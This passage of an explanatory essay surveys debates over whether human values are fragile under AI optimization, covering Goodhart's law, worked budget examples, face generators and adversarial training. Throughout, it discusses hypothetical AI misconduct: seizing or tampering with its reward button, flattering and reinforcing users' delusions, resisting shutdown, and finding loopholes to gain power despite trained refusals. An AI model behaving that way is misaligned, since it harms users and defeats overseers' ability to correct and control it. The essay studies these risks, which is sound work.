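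Barnett and Yudkowsky argued again in 2024, below the wishes essay. Yudkowsky accepted that a perfect black box for judging outcomes might simplify some approaches to alignment, but he did not think they would then work, because nobody knows how to make an AI pursue a chosen goal, including outcomes the box rates highly. He also argued that the box has to exist somewhere in the physical world. If it is a person pressing a button, an AI that experiments to find out what controls the button will discover that it can drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett was more hopeful that supervisors could stay in control, since checking work is usually easier than producing it and simpler tools could help with the checking.

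A commenter on the defenders' side used an example to explain why a short pointer might not help. Alice wants to grow meat in vats and needs cells with about 500 particular gene variants. Bob tells her that her target has become simple because a new paper gives a formula for scoring any genome, and she just needs the one that scores highest. Alice agrees that the target is now simple for a computer with the formula on its disk. But her cells don't have the formula, so they are no more likely than before to develop the 500 variants by themselves, and she still has no technique for editing the cells.

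As the story illustrates, calling something "simple" means little unless one says what it is simple for. But developers may not be in Alice's position. A further commenter replied that everyone was in her predicament when Yudkowsky wrote his early essays, whereas there are now several proposals for using what a model has learned to direct what it does. Ordinary fine-tuning already gives developers some control over the process. In the story's terms, they can breed for the result even though they can't choose the 500 variants individually.

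### Simple for a machine that already knows a lot

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put this more exactly. He wrote that what matters is how complex a goal is given the AI's world model, meaning everything it has learned about how the world works. The Kolmogorov complexity of a goal G, written K(G), is the length of the shortest program that outputs G. The conditional complexity K(G | W) is the length of the shortest program that outputs G when it can also read the world model W. K(G) can be enormous even when K(G | W) is small. For example, a full description of Lima would fill volumes, but anyone with an atlas can identify it from "the capital of Peru".

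This accommodates Barnett's point without giving up the claim that values are complex. K(G) is as large as before, and language models are evidence that K(G | W) may be modest. But a modest K(G | W) does not imply that training will find G. Hubinger asks which goal is simplest among those that the world model can express and that lead to good performance in training. Given W, "do what is good for people" may be short, but so may "do whatever the raters will approve of" and perhaps other goals that nobody has thought of.

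If training favored goals in proportion to 2^−L, where L is the length of the goal's description, a rival just ten bits shorter than the intended goal would start with an advantage of 1,024 to 1. The approval goal also fits the training data slightly better, because raters make mistakes, and a model that aims at their approval will reproduce those mistakes and be rewarded for them. Real training does not follow this formula, and nobody can yet say precisely which goals it favors. Still, Hubinger has framed the disagreement so that evidence could settle whether the intended goal wins, as the critics' case requires, or has rivals that are shorter or fit the data better, as the defenders' case requires.

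Soares accepted the framework in a separate exchange. He said that values might be complex in the ordinary sense but simple relative to everything an AI has observed, in which case their complexity would not be a great obstacle. He did not expect this, because he saw little evidence that language models' concepts of value are compact or correct. He noted that monkeys have no concept of genetic fitness, even though evolution selected them only for that. His correspondent replied that the meanings of words are concepts, so a model that understands human text must have human concepts. That seems right for everyday concepts, but Soares wanted a stricter one that would still be worth optimizing for under great optimization pressure, and he denied that ordinary people could directly supply one either.

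### Squirrels, sugar and contraception

His remark about monkeys comes from an analogy on which Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection shaped humans only to pass on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. Yudkowsky made the same comparison years earlier in *Thou Art Godshatter*, where he imagined creatures that cared only about their genes. They would give up candy as soon as it harmed their chances of reproducing, and would have no interest in sex with birth control.

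In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain how the gap arises, starting with squirrels. Squirrels hide nuts for the winter, apparently without knowing why. A squirrel that stored food as part of a plan to pass on its genes would need concepts of winter, hunger and mating. Its ancestors had to survive winters long before they could have had a brain capable of such planning, so selection produced an urge to hide nuts instead. The urge doesn't work very well. Studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70 percent of what they bury, and the main reason seems to be that they forget where they put it.

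Human appetites have a similar history. Sweetness correlated with nutrition, and nutrition with having children, so a liking for sweet things was a proxy for a proxy. It worked well until people could make food that was sweeter than anything in nature and bad for them. Yudkowsky and Soares think training shapes AI in the same way, by strengthening whatever mechanism most easily produces better behavior now. Their example is flattery. Developers wanted models that help people, and raters liked being praised, so some models acquired something like an urge to flatter, which did damage when the user was losing touch with reality.

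In a 2025 Clearer Thinking interview, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Soares used that case to illustrate the gap between knowing human values and pursuing them. When asked whether to tell someone with symptoms of psychosis to get some sleep or that they are the chosen one, a model will recommend sleep. But in long conversations with people in that state, models had sometimes encouraged the delusion. This is a very clear example of a model knowing the right thing to do and not doing it, although an urge to please is a fairly ordinary failing rather than an alien one.

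Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, published the most direct reply to the analogy later in 2025. Evolution could not have made humans want genetic fitness, because until quite recently no human had the concept. Language models, by contrast, learn what people mean by "helpfulness" and "honesty" during pretraining, before the training that does most to shape their conduct. He grants that a model can understand a concept and be indifferent to it, but he thinks a concept learned early is more likely to structure the model's motives.

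In Hubinger's terms, K(G | W) was very large for evolution because W contained nothing about genes, while for a language model it may be small. This difference removes one of the two reasons why the squirrel got an urge instead of a plan. The other reason, that selection favored whatever worked soonest, still applies. A crude urge to please can be easier for a model to learn than helpfulness, even if the model has both concepts.

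Other critics object that developers have more control over training than the analogy suggests. Quintin Pope argued in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that evolution could not select against a desire for ice cream in our ancestors because they had none, whereas researchers can deliberately put a model in such a situation and train it to behave. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* proposes comparing training to breeding instead, because breeders, like developers, choose the environment as well as the survivors. Paul Christiano, who did early work on training models from human feedback, also prefers this analogy. He expects that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would be friendly and correctable across the range of things humans now do. With careful breeders in charge throughout, he thinks this might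 fail only at abilities far above ours.

Breeding is a better comparison than evolution for how much developers control. It is less reassuring than it looks because breeders select on what they can see. Christiano expects it to break down at some point, and Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about systems that may well be past that point. Perhaps neither analogy should carry much weight now that there is plenty of direct evidence about how trained models behave in unfamiliar situations. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the argument from evolution to estimating the casualties of a particular war from the average of all wars when there are reports from the front.

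Soares replies that a model's good behavior in training fits both hopeful and gloomy accounts of its motives. In the ancestral environment, he told Clearer Thinking, humans would have looked like devoted reproducers whether they cared about reproduction itself or about things that happened to lead to it. Only a case where the two theories predict different behavior, such as the invention of birth control, can show which is right. Soares thinks the informative cases for models are likewise the odd ones in which their behavior goes wrong.

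Carlsmith objects that pessimists often count strange misbehavior against AI but give no credit when it doesn't happen. Probability theory supports him. Suppose a model with strange motives has an 80 percent chance of misbehaving badly in some new situation, and a model with decent motives has a 40 percent chance. If the model misbehaves, the odds that it has strange motives double. If it behaves well, those odds must fall, in this case to a third of what they were. Soares is right that good behavior is weak evidence where both theories predict it, but in unfamiliar situations, where their predictions differ, it must be at least some evidence against strange motives.

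### Predicting people and being like them

Some critics, including Garriga-Alonso and Barnett's co-authors, now say that training on human text gives models human motives as well as human knowledge. The supplement replies with an analogy in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*. An excellent actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar may become able to imitate any of them perfectly, but she won't become drunk. Being drunk would make her predictions worse, so anyone adjusting her brain to improve them would learn to avoid changes that made her drunk.

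Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to kindness. They write that a model trained only on humanity's kindest words might move them to tears, but its words would still be a performance. On another page of the supplement, *Doesn’t the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, they warn more generally that "What Claude says" is not the same as "what Claude prefers."

The actress analogy is a good argument against assuming that a model feels whatever it describes. It is weaker on values, because it depends on drunkenness interfering with prediction, and kindness doesn't obviously do so. Training for prediction wouldn't tend to remove a kind disposition if one arose, though it wouldn't especially tend to create one either. The actress also had a character of her own before she went to the bar. A network starts out as random numbers, so any character behind its performance must also come from training,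 much of which consists of human words. Yudkowsky and Soares reasonably ask for a further argument that when companies deliberately train for humane behavior, whatever underlies the behavior comes to resemble it. But they also need an argument that it comes to resemble something else, and for that they rely mainly on evolution.

### What each side concedes

The defenders have conceded more about identification than the tone of the dispute suggests. Soares agrees that language models don't fit one scenario that could have supported the old worry, in which an AI has a simple mathematical design and grows up with hardly any exposure to humanity. He also thinks that pointing an AI at human judgment, instead of describing goodness to it, is probably the right broad answer to the problem most people first think of, and that learning values would then not be especially hard. He would still not point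 it at a language model's imitation of a person, since small flaws in how the imitation reflects could grow into large differences in what it ends up wanting. He also estimates that picking something worth optimizing for is less than a fifth of the whole problem, so progress on that part can't change his overall view much.

Yudkowsky called the central role of language models slightly good news, because developers might manage to make readable sentences an essential part of how an AI thinks. He considered it much worse news that AI came from deep learning at all, since nobody understands what goes on inside the networks. In any case, he would not want to make a model's predictions of moral talk the goal of a superintelligence. He would rather install something like corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown, but he doubts that human text teaches it, because humans don't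 have it. One commenter replied that people constantly write about following someone's wishes and taking correction, which gives a model at least the material to learn it from.

Vojta Kovarik, another participant on the defenders' side, went further than any of the three and wrote that current language models do care about our preferences. In his view, the problem was always to get powerful AIs to care robustly. That means they don't also care about other things or confuse what is good with what people approve of, and they keep caring under much stronger optimization. This position is easier to defend than the slogan about the genie, but less simple, because a machine that cares somewhat, and might go on caring, is not the genie in Bensinger's essay.

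Among the critics, Barnett accepts that the wishes parable is sound within its limits and that a good value function does not make anything care about it. Carlsmith concedes more. He finds it quite plausible that the motives of present models would look strange to us if we understood them, and that this will remain true of stronger models. He is also willing to assume that a future optimized extremely hard for long-term goals that are not exactly right would be roughly worthless by human standards. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether anyone needs to build a system with such goals. He argues that an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power can be odd in many ways and still be safe, much as an image classifier can be useful although some doctored pictures fool it. Even so, he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human machines with strange drives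 to turn down chances to take control.

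## A middle view: fragility depends on the kind of error and how hard it is optimized

Grace and Yudkowsky have different errors in mind when they discuss fragility, and each could be right about their own case. Several writers have concluded that we can't say whether value is fragile without specifying which errors the machine makes, how to measure their size, and how hard the machine then optimizes.

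### Fragile to what?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued for this in a review of Grace's 2019 post and the discussion beneath it. He treats fragility as sensitivity, meaning how much worse the result is for people when a starting point changes a little, given some account of how events unfold from it. The answer depends on what one changes. Disturbing the training of a system that is still learning human values is different from altering the finished goal of a system that maximizes that goal.

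Whether value is fragile also depends on what happens afterwards, which Turner calls the dynamics. He contrasts a maximizer with a quantilizer, a proposed kind of AI that picks at random from its best-scoring options (the top 1 percent, say) instead of always taking the best one. Given the same flawed goal, the two could produce very different futures. Turner thinks people in the discussion were talking past each other because they assumed different dynamics. Two people may agree completely about the values, but the one who expects a single machine to take over suddenly and maximize a fixed goal will say that value is fragile, while the one who expects slow change, with many partly aligned systems keeping each other in check, will say that it isn't.

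Turner reads Yudkowsky's original thesis as a claim about the future in general, with AI as one application. Unless something steers events toward what people value, there is no reason for events to go that way, and no course of action serves every goal at once. Turner proved that, in a standard mathematical model of sequential choice, an agent with no idea which goal is correct cannot guarantee itself more than half of what it could have achieved. This is a good reason to think that something has to steer, but the fragility thesis is about how exact the steering must be.

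Wentworth defended a different diagnosis in his reply to Turner. Calling a machine's values "slightly" wrong requires a measure of distance between values, and nobody knows the right one. A neural network may represent two descriptions as far apart when they seem nearly the same to a person, or as close together when the difference between them would be disastrous for people. Similarly, a program that compares photographs pixel by pixel may rate a cat as more similar to a dog in the same pose than to the same cat seen from behind.

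Wentworth would account for Turner's dynamics through the choice of distance measure. If one machine takes over suddenly, the relevant measure is the machine's own notion of similarity. If AI-run companies gradually gain power, outcomes that earn similar profits count as close. Researchers could then work out once whether value is fragile under a given measure and reuse the answer wherever that measure applies.

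Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that machine learning seems very good at learning distances from data. Wentworth answered that a network's distances may be excellent for prediction without matching the human ones, and that people could not tell whether they matched. He compared the situation to designing the world's longest bridge, where a sensible engineer would not rely on the record of millions of ordinary bridges, however good it was. Shah replied that he was predicting what would happen, not offering a guarantee. Shah's standard suits fragility better, since fragility is a claim about what would happen. But anyone deciding whether to switch on such a machine has good reason to prefer Wentworth's.

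### Optimizing far beyond the familiar

In informal notes, Carlsmith defines value fragility as a relation between two agents, A and B, whose values differ slightly even after both have reflected. Value is fragile between them if a future optimized very intensely for A's values would, by default, have little value according to B's.

Carlsmith separates this from the question of whether agents who start out slightly different would end up with the same values after reflection. People might begin far apart and all reach the same conclusions, even if a small difference in those conclusions would have been ruinous, or they might disagree forever and still be happy in each other's ideal futures. Ordinary differences between people are alarming only if some of them survive reflection and prove ruinous under optimization. Carlsmith's best guess is that slightly different versions of one person would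 often converge. He would not be surprised if the futures that other humans chose on reflection were pretty great by his own standards too.

Some pairs of values don't meet the definition. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist will be content with a universe full of them. People who care mainly about preventing suffering have little to fear from a universe of rocks. If A cares even somewhat about how things go for B, A may set aside enough resources to satisfy B, at least if B's wants are modest. Where value is fragile in both directions, an AI may regard a future run by humans as nearly worthless, and so have more reason to gamble on seizing control.

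The usual argument for fragility comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become a poor guide once people optimize for it. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives everyday examples of such measures, including test scores as a stand-in for education and step counts as a stand-in for health. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish several ways in which this goes wrong, and the fragility argument uses the one known as extremal Goodhart. Carlsmith reconstructs it roughly as follows:

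1. Among the options that people normally meet, the true values and the slightly wrong ones give similar verdicts.
2. A powerful optimizer searches a much larger space of options, and over most of that space the agreement breaks down.
3. So the fact that an option gets the highest possible score from the wrong values tells us nothing about its true value.
4. We should therefore expect it to be about as good as an option drawn at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to us.

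The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, illustrates the breakdown by comparing moral theories to train lines that share a route across San Francisco. Any of the lines will take a passenger from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but further out one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs.

Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement fails. It doesn't always fail, for example when a score is the sum of true value and an independent error, and very large errors are much rarer than very large values. Choosing ever higher scores then also yields ever higher value. (A commenter on a related discussion proved theorems about this with Drake Thomas.) The danger comes when errors can be extreme too. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman et al., 2024) studies Goodhart's law in agents trained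 on rewards, where it predicts that optimizing a proxy beyond some critical point worsens performance on the real objective.

The argument also seems to prove too much, because it applies to people as well as AIs. Some utilitarians want as much happiness as possible and others want only to minimize suffering. They have similar brains and similar influences, but under extreme optimization the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith extends the reasoning until a person can't trust even their own future self, whose values may have changed after reading a book or falling in love. Most of us do not think that a friend's ideal future would be worthless, so either the argument needs limits or we should fear our friends' values much more than we do. Carlsmith notes that the size of the difference is a natural place to look for a limit, because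 AIs differ from people far more than people differ from one another. That leaves Grace's question of how large a difference is too large.

### Ten goods and one budget

A worked example shows how much depends on the kind of error. Suppose that there are ten goods, such as friendship, knowledge and play, and that a machine has 10 units of resources to divide among them. The value of the resulting future is the product of the ten amounts, each raised to the power 0.1:

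V = x₁^0.1 × x₂^0.1 × … × x₁₀^0.1

The best plan spends one unit on each good, which gives V = 1. The machine instead perfectly maximizes a proxy that differs from V in one respect.

| Error in the proxy | What the machine does | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Powers of 0.11 on five goods and 0.09 on the other five | Spends 1.1 units on each of the five and 0.9 on each of the rest | 0.995 |
| A power of 0.001 on one good and 0.111 on each of the others | Spends 0.01 units on that good and 1.11 on each of the others | 0.69 |
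| One good left out | Spends nothing on that good | 0 |
| A worthless item earns an extra 0.09 per unit | Buys none of it | 1 |
| A worthless item earns an extra 0.11 per unit | Buys nothing else | 0 |

Uneven weights do little harm because value is nearly flat around its peak, so the loss grows with the square of the error. Powers of 0.12 and 0.08 would reduce value by about 2 percent, roughly four times as much as 0.11 and 0.09. Wentworth sketched a more general version of this argument for Turner. In his version, value falls steeply in some directions away from the best possible world and hardly at all in others, so a wrong goal does little harm if circumstances let the machine move only in directions where value hardly falls.

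As with novelty and pleasure, omitting a good is much worse than undervaluing it, and here even a hundredth of the proper weight secures more than two-thirds of the possible value. When the machine spends evenly on the ten goods, each unit spent adds 0.1 to V. The machine spends nothing on the worthless item if it earns less than 0.1 per unit and everything on it if it earns more, so a small change in that rate, from 0.09 to 0.11, turns the best possible future into a worthless one.

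All these figures assume that the machine controls the whole budget. If it controlled only one unit, and people spent the other nine evenly on the goods, the item that earns 0.11 would reduce the value to 0.9 instead of zero. If a law forced the machine to spend half a unit on the good its proxy omits, the future would be worth 0.98. This is Turner's point about dynamics, since the error is the same in each case and only the machine's power to act on it has changed.

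The results also depend on how the goods combine. If value were the average of the square roots of the ten amounts, leaving out one good would reduce it by only about 5 percent. The item at 0.11 would take about four-fifths of the budget and leave a future worth 0.45, which is a severe loss but not the near-total one the fragility thesis predicts. Yudkowsky's claim about boredom requires something closer to multiplication, in which no amount of the other goods can make up for the missing one.

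A reader of Carlsmith's notes made the related point that Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the true value for every possible option, the option that maximizes it is at most 2ε worse than the best option. In the worst case, the proxy scores the best option ε too low and the chosen one ε too high. So a proxy that is nearly right everywhere is safe to maximize, however strongly it is optimized.

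The item that earns 0.11 per unit doesn't violate this bound. The proxy overrates a future in which the whole budget goes to the item by 1.1, more than the total value of the best future. But it overrates a future in which only 1 percent of the budget goes to the item by just 0.011. If people had only seen futures like the second, they would find the proxy accurate to about one part in a hundred in every case they checked. Tests on familiar cases can therefore show that a proxy is close to human values in those cases without showing whether it is safe to maximize.

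In terms of the example, Grace is mostly thinking of uneven weights, and Yudkowsky's 2009 essay is mostly about omissions. But Yudkowsky has since said that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not argue very hard for the old thesis, because present technology is too crude to produce "that kind of close miss." In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says he now expects that developers will get some parts of a goal roughly right on the training data, but that those parts will reach their maximum somewhere quite unexpected.

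That is closer to the worthless item, and to the molecular smiley faces in his old fable. Grace's point that image generators rarely leave out the nose is a reasonable answer to the essay, but it doesn't address this later worry. A machine could weight all ten goods exactly right and still ruin the outcome by rewarding an eleventh thing that nobody thought to check.

### Refusing actions and optimizing futures

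The machines in the example all choose the future that scores highest. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that developers don't have to build such machines and that the alternative tolerates much more error.

Carlsmith contrasts two aims. One is what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, whose values are so good that people could let it optimize all the future galaxies without ever correcting it. Even a perfect sovereign would take control of the world, on the standard argument that power helps with almost any long-term goal, though it would use that power well. The other aim, which Carlsmith prefers, is an AI that follows instructions and never takes control. Its safety depends mostly on which actions it refuses, and much less on which distant outcomes it favors.

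Carlsmith's model for this is a person who will not lie. They refuse any action that is a lie, even if refusing will predictably lead them to tell five lies later. Honesty rules out some options, and they choose among the rest on other grounds, without trying to minimize the number of lies in the world or find the most honest action possible. Carlsmith compares this to recognizing cats in unfamiliar photographs, which he thinks requires a less exact concept of a cat than producing the most catlike image possible.

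Suppose that an AI cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some strange cases. Two honest people would also disagree about some strange cases, and that alone is no reason to trust only one of them. The AI's error is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in a situation the AI meets, and in a way that lets it do something catastrophic. In the example of the ten goods, maximizing leads to the error because the score is highest where the proxy is most wrong, whereas a filter has no such tendency. Even an AI that did look for the most schmonest action might behave very oddly, but Carlsmith sees no particular reason why that action would involve taking over the world.

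Carlsmith adds that nobody has offered an argument for the fragility of corrigibility comparable to the one for the fragility of value. Such an argument would have to show that slightly different decision rules that produce identical behavior in training would probably lead to a catastrophic power grab later. Without it, showing that a model's values are imperfect, or even alien, isn't enough to show that disaster follows. But the lack of an argument is not evidence of safety, and Carlsmith presents his view as a guess.

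People also want AIs that get things done, which creates a problem for the proposal. An AI told to make its owner a lot of money over the next ten years has a reason to resist being shut down in the second year. Carlsmith concedes that at least some AIs will have to pursue such long-term outcomes, and that doing so will push against the refusals developers have trained into them. Writers on alignment call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, and the wisher at the Outcome Pump faced it too. If the AI refuses to lie, it finds a way to gain power through technically true statements, or builds another AI that is willing to lie.

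When many harmful plans would work, at least one is more likely to get past the AI's refusals. Suppose each harmful plan has an independent 1 percent chance of getting past them. If ten plans would work, the chance that at least one gets past is about 10 percent. If a thousand would work, the chance is above 99.9 percent, so an AI that searches hard enough will almost certainly find one it doesn't object to.

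Carlsmith's main answer is that the objection assumes an AI with a huge number of easy routes to power. Developers can close many of these routes from outside by limiting what the AI can access and watching what it does, especially while AIs are only moderately more capable than people. The AI's refusals then have to hold only in the situations it encounters. He also thinks that people can name many of the worst actions in advance. They may not need a long list of prohibitions if an AI can understand a general instruction to accept correction, and they could use other AIs to look for loopholes first.

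He does not favor making the prohibitions absolute. An AI that gave infinite weight to never lying might become obsessed with the tiny chance that any given sentence was false. So the weight has to be finite, but large enough that the AI doesn't decide a particular lie is worth telling.

This is a fairly good answer for AIs of intermediate ability, which Carlsmith cares most about because he hopes to use their work to make later systems safe. It is weaker for a superintelligence, which might have thousands of routes to power, including some that no human would recognize as such. Carlsmith wants researchers to have found another approach by the time anyone builds one.

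One reader of the essay objected to its basic design. Corrigibility originally meant that an AI would have no wish to get around correction, whereas Carlsmith's AI makes plans that its scruples stop it from carrying out. The reader expected present training methods to produce a powerful planner with only a thin layer of refusals on top, and proposed making the human's continued control the AI's main goal. That would remove the conflict between the AI's plans and its scruples, but the AI would again be pursuing a goal with all its ability, and developers would need to get that goal right. The reader hoped that a roughly correct version would be enough, because an AI that wanted to keep people in control might also want to correct its own mistakes about what that involves.

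## Whether the success of face generators carries over to values

Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile by describing the future that would result from removing one component of it. Grace replied that the same argument would show that human faces are fragile, since a face with no nose hardly looks like a human face, yet programs that learn from photographs don't leave out noses. She looked at faces from thispersondoesnotexist.com, which shows newly generated faces, and almost none were obviously misshapen. She once saw one made of neon green goo, but guessed that anyone who cared could make such failures rare. She thought that if AI learned her values as well as it learns faces, it might carry them out better than she does.

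Soares objected to the step from learning a concept to acting on it. He accepted that AI can learn what a face is, but claimed that the most face-like image it could find would not look much like a face to us. "Wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human," he wrote on Twitter. A long argument followed, much of it about what "most face-like" could mean for a program built to produce ordinary faces.

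### How the generators work

The website used StyleGAN, a kind of generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator, D, takes an image and estimates the probability that it is a real photograph. Training adjusts D to push its estimate toward 1 on photographs and toward 0 on generated images, while adjusting G to push D(G(z)) toward 1. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police.

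This explains why noseless faces are so rare. A missing nose is about the easiest fault for a discriminator to detect, so training removes it early. The faults that survive are those the discriminator has not learned to detect.

Diffusion models later overtook GANs in image quality. Developers add random noise to photographs and train a network to remove it. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) explains that the program makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and modifying it step by step, using the network and controlled random noise, until a realistic image appears. Ho, Jain and Abbeel used this method in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) to match the quality of an established GAN on one set of photographs.

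Both kinds of generator produce samples, meaning they draw pictures at random from something close to the distribution of real photographs. Searching for the picture with the highest score is different, even if the score is simply probability. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and someone tosses it a hundred times. The most probable sequence is a hundred heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are more than 10^28 sequences with 60 heads and only one with a hundred, so in practice nobody will see a hundred. A program that imitates the coin perfectly will therefore produce a mix of heads and tails, while a program that searches for the most probable sequence will always return a hundred heads.

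### The average face and the most probable picture

A commenter on Grace's essay suggested that the natural way to get a generator's most face-like face is to set its random inputs to their most probable values, which lie at the center of their range. The commenter did this with a version of StyleGAN and got a normal human face.

The paper that introduced StyleGAN, *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), reports much the same. StyleGAN first converts z into another list of numbers, w, and the average of these lists, w̄, produces what the paper calls "a sort of an average face". Users can move any face toward this average with the formula

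w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

where ψ is less than 1, and a value of 0 gives the average face itself. Smaller values tend to improve the pictures but make them more alike. Pushing StyleGAN toward its center therefore yields blander faces, and certainly no monsters.

However, the most probable input need not produce the most probable picture. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) looked for the pictures to which diffusion models assign the highest probability density. They ran the usual process partway and then switched off the random noise, which steers the picture toward a peak in probability density. Switching it off early tended to produce blank images. Switching it off later produced cartoons, although the training photographs included none, and switching it off near the end produced blurs.

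Ordinary sampling never finds these pictures. In one test, none of 512 ordinary samples was as probable as the picture the new method found. Karczewski and colleagues also found that blurring real photographs of faces always raised their probability. The model assigned lower probability to images with more detail, as measured by compressed file size, with a correlation of 97 percent.

The same team's next paper bears directly on the commenter's test. In *Devil is in the Details*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025) studied the effect of shrinking a diffusion model's starting noise toward zero, the counterpart of moving toward StyleGAN's center. The picture keeps its subject but loses detail. Even mild selection for probability doesn't help much. In *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025), keeping the most probable 10,000 of 12,000 generated pictures favored simple images with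 clean backgrounds over good ones.

The models may still have learned faces well, since even a perfect model of the coin would give a hundred heads the highest probability. Probability is the wrong thing to maximize if one wants a good picture, because a blurred face can be more probable than a sharp one without being more like a face. So the cartoons count against the idea that a good generator keeps producing sensible pictures however hard one optimizes. But they are not quite what Soares predicted, since he was talking about a score for being a face rather than a probability.

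### Searching for a high score

Grace's defenders replied that nobody uses generators to maximize such a score. One of them wrote that using more computing power to train or run a diffusion model only makes the faces more realistic. Earlier programs such as Google's DeepDream did alter pictures to strengthen a classifier's response, with hallucinatory results, but in the defenders' view Soares was criticizing a method that the field had abandoned.

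Soares's defenders answered that an AI choosing among plans has to use its values to score options, and nobody uses a face generator that way. Someone trying to write an excellent essay needs to be able to judge how good an essay is, even one unlike any they have read. The most probable essay, which is perhaps one word long, is of no interest to them. An AI that picks the plan with the best predicted outcome likewise needs a scoring function that stays accurate on whatever the search turns up. The counterpart of a face generator would be a program that produces ordinary states of the world, of which we already have plenty.

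A face generator's rare failures matter much more when someone searches its output for the highest score than when someone takes a single sample. Suppose one generated face in 10,000 is green goo, and a program for scoring faces happens to give goo its top mark. Someone who generates a single face will almost certainly get a normal one, but someone who generates 50,000 and keeps the highest scorer will get goo more than 99 percent of the time, even though the generator is equally good in both cases.

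Image classifiers do have such weak spots. Training a classifier involves calculating how each of its internal numbers affects its error. Applying the same calculation to a picture's pixels shows how to change them to increase the error. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on what these attacks imply for alignment, describes how changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier extremely confident in a nonsensical answer. Researchers call such an altered picture an adversarial example.

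The computer scientist Bill Hibbard once proposed training machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and using the result as the values of more complex machines. Yudkowsky replied that such machines might fill the world with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard thought the objection silly, because by the time machines were that powerful, recognizers would be more accurate than people and unlikely to mistake tiny pictures of smiles for happy humans. But a classifier can be extremely accurate on natural inputs and still fail badly when a system searches for inputs that it scores highly.

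An experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, which *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts, shows this without pictures. They trained a network to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. After a million examples, the network made no mistakes on 10 million new points. Yet the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid, and most of its axes either fell short of the inner sphere or extended beyond the outer one. Random points almost never land near the end of any one axis, so testing missed the errors, but someone searching for a misclassified point could find one by looking there.

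Nobody in the discussion produced the highest-scoring image for a face generator's discriminator, though several people were sure it would be horrible. The closest real test used monkeys, which have neurons in their visual cortex that fire more for faces than for other objects. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, used a search program to evolve images that made such neurons fire as fast as possible. The images excited the neurons about as strongly as real faces, and sometimes more strongly. One neuron fired 26 times a second above its resting rate for human faces and 64 times for the images evolved to excite it.

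People rarely saw these images as faces. When asked to describe them in one word, they wrote "monkey" 14 percent of the time and "face" only 4 percent. The program could draw recognizable faces, because when Bardon and colleagues had it imitate photographs of faces, viewers answered "face", "man" or "woman" 63 percent of the time. Soares would have expected this result. An important caveat is that a single neuron is only a small part of what a monkey uses to recognize a face, and the whole animal might be much harder to fool.

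### Whether training can remove the weak spots

Developers can train a classifier on the very attacks that defeat it. Aleksander Madry and colleagues expressed the aim as a contest:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, θ is the classifier's internal numbers, and L is the size of its error. The attacker picks the change δ, no larger than ε, that increases the error most, and training then adjusts θ to reduce that error.

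*Ironing Out the Squiggles* reports a test of this on handwritten digits. Attacks on the resulting classifier stopped looking like random specks. The attacker had to make changes that a person would recognize, such as erasing part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 4 or a 7. The classifier still had weaknesses, particularly against other methods of attack.

Guy Gaziv and colleagues got a more surprising result with photographs. They trained classifiers to resist changes of up to 10 units, then searched for changes of up to 30 units that would alter the classifier's answer. Two typical photographs in the collection are about 130 units apart. People who saw the altered pictures for less than a second often changed their answers too, while random changes of the same size had no effect on them. So the search had found images that looked like the wrong animal to people as well as to the classifier,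 rather than noise.

These experiments bear on a disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2018. Yudkowsky expected neural networks to keep "weird squiggles", inputs that look normal but break the learned concept, and he did not think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that a network needs more capacity and data to classify every slightly altered image correctly than to classify most of them, but that adversarial training would probably work given enough of both. Madry's group did find that robust classifiers generally have to be larger. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes the work of Gaziv's group as a clue that Christiano may be right, which seems reasonable for images.

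It is much less clear how to do the same for values, because adversarial training relies on a rule for which changes should not affect the answer. With photographs the rule is easy, since a picture of a dog with slightly altered pixels is still a picture of a dog. A commenter on the essay pointed out that no such rule is available when the attacker is a superintelligence rearranging the universe. This is again Wentworth's complaint that nobody knows how to measure which differences are small. Developers could ask people to label each strange case, but that would be slow, and the altered animal pictures suggest that people can be fooled too.

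### Sampling plans instead of maximizing a score

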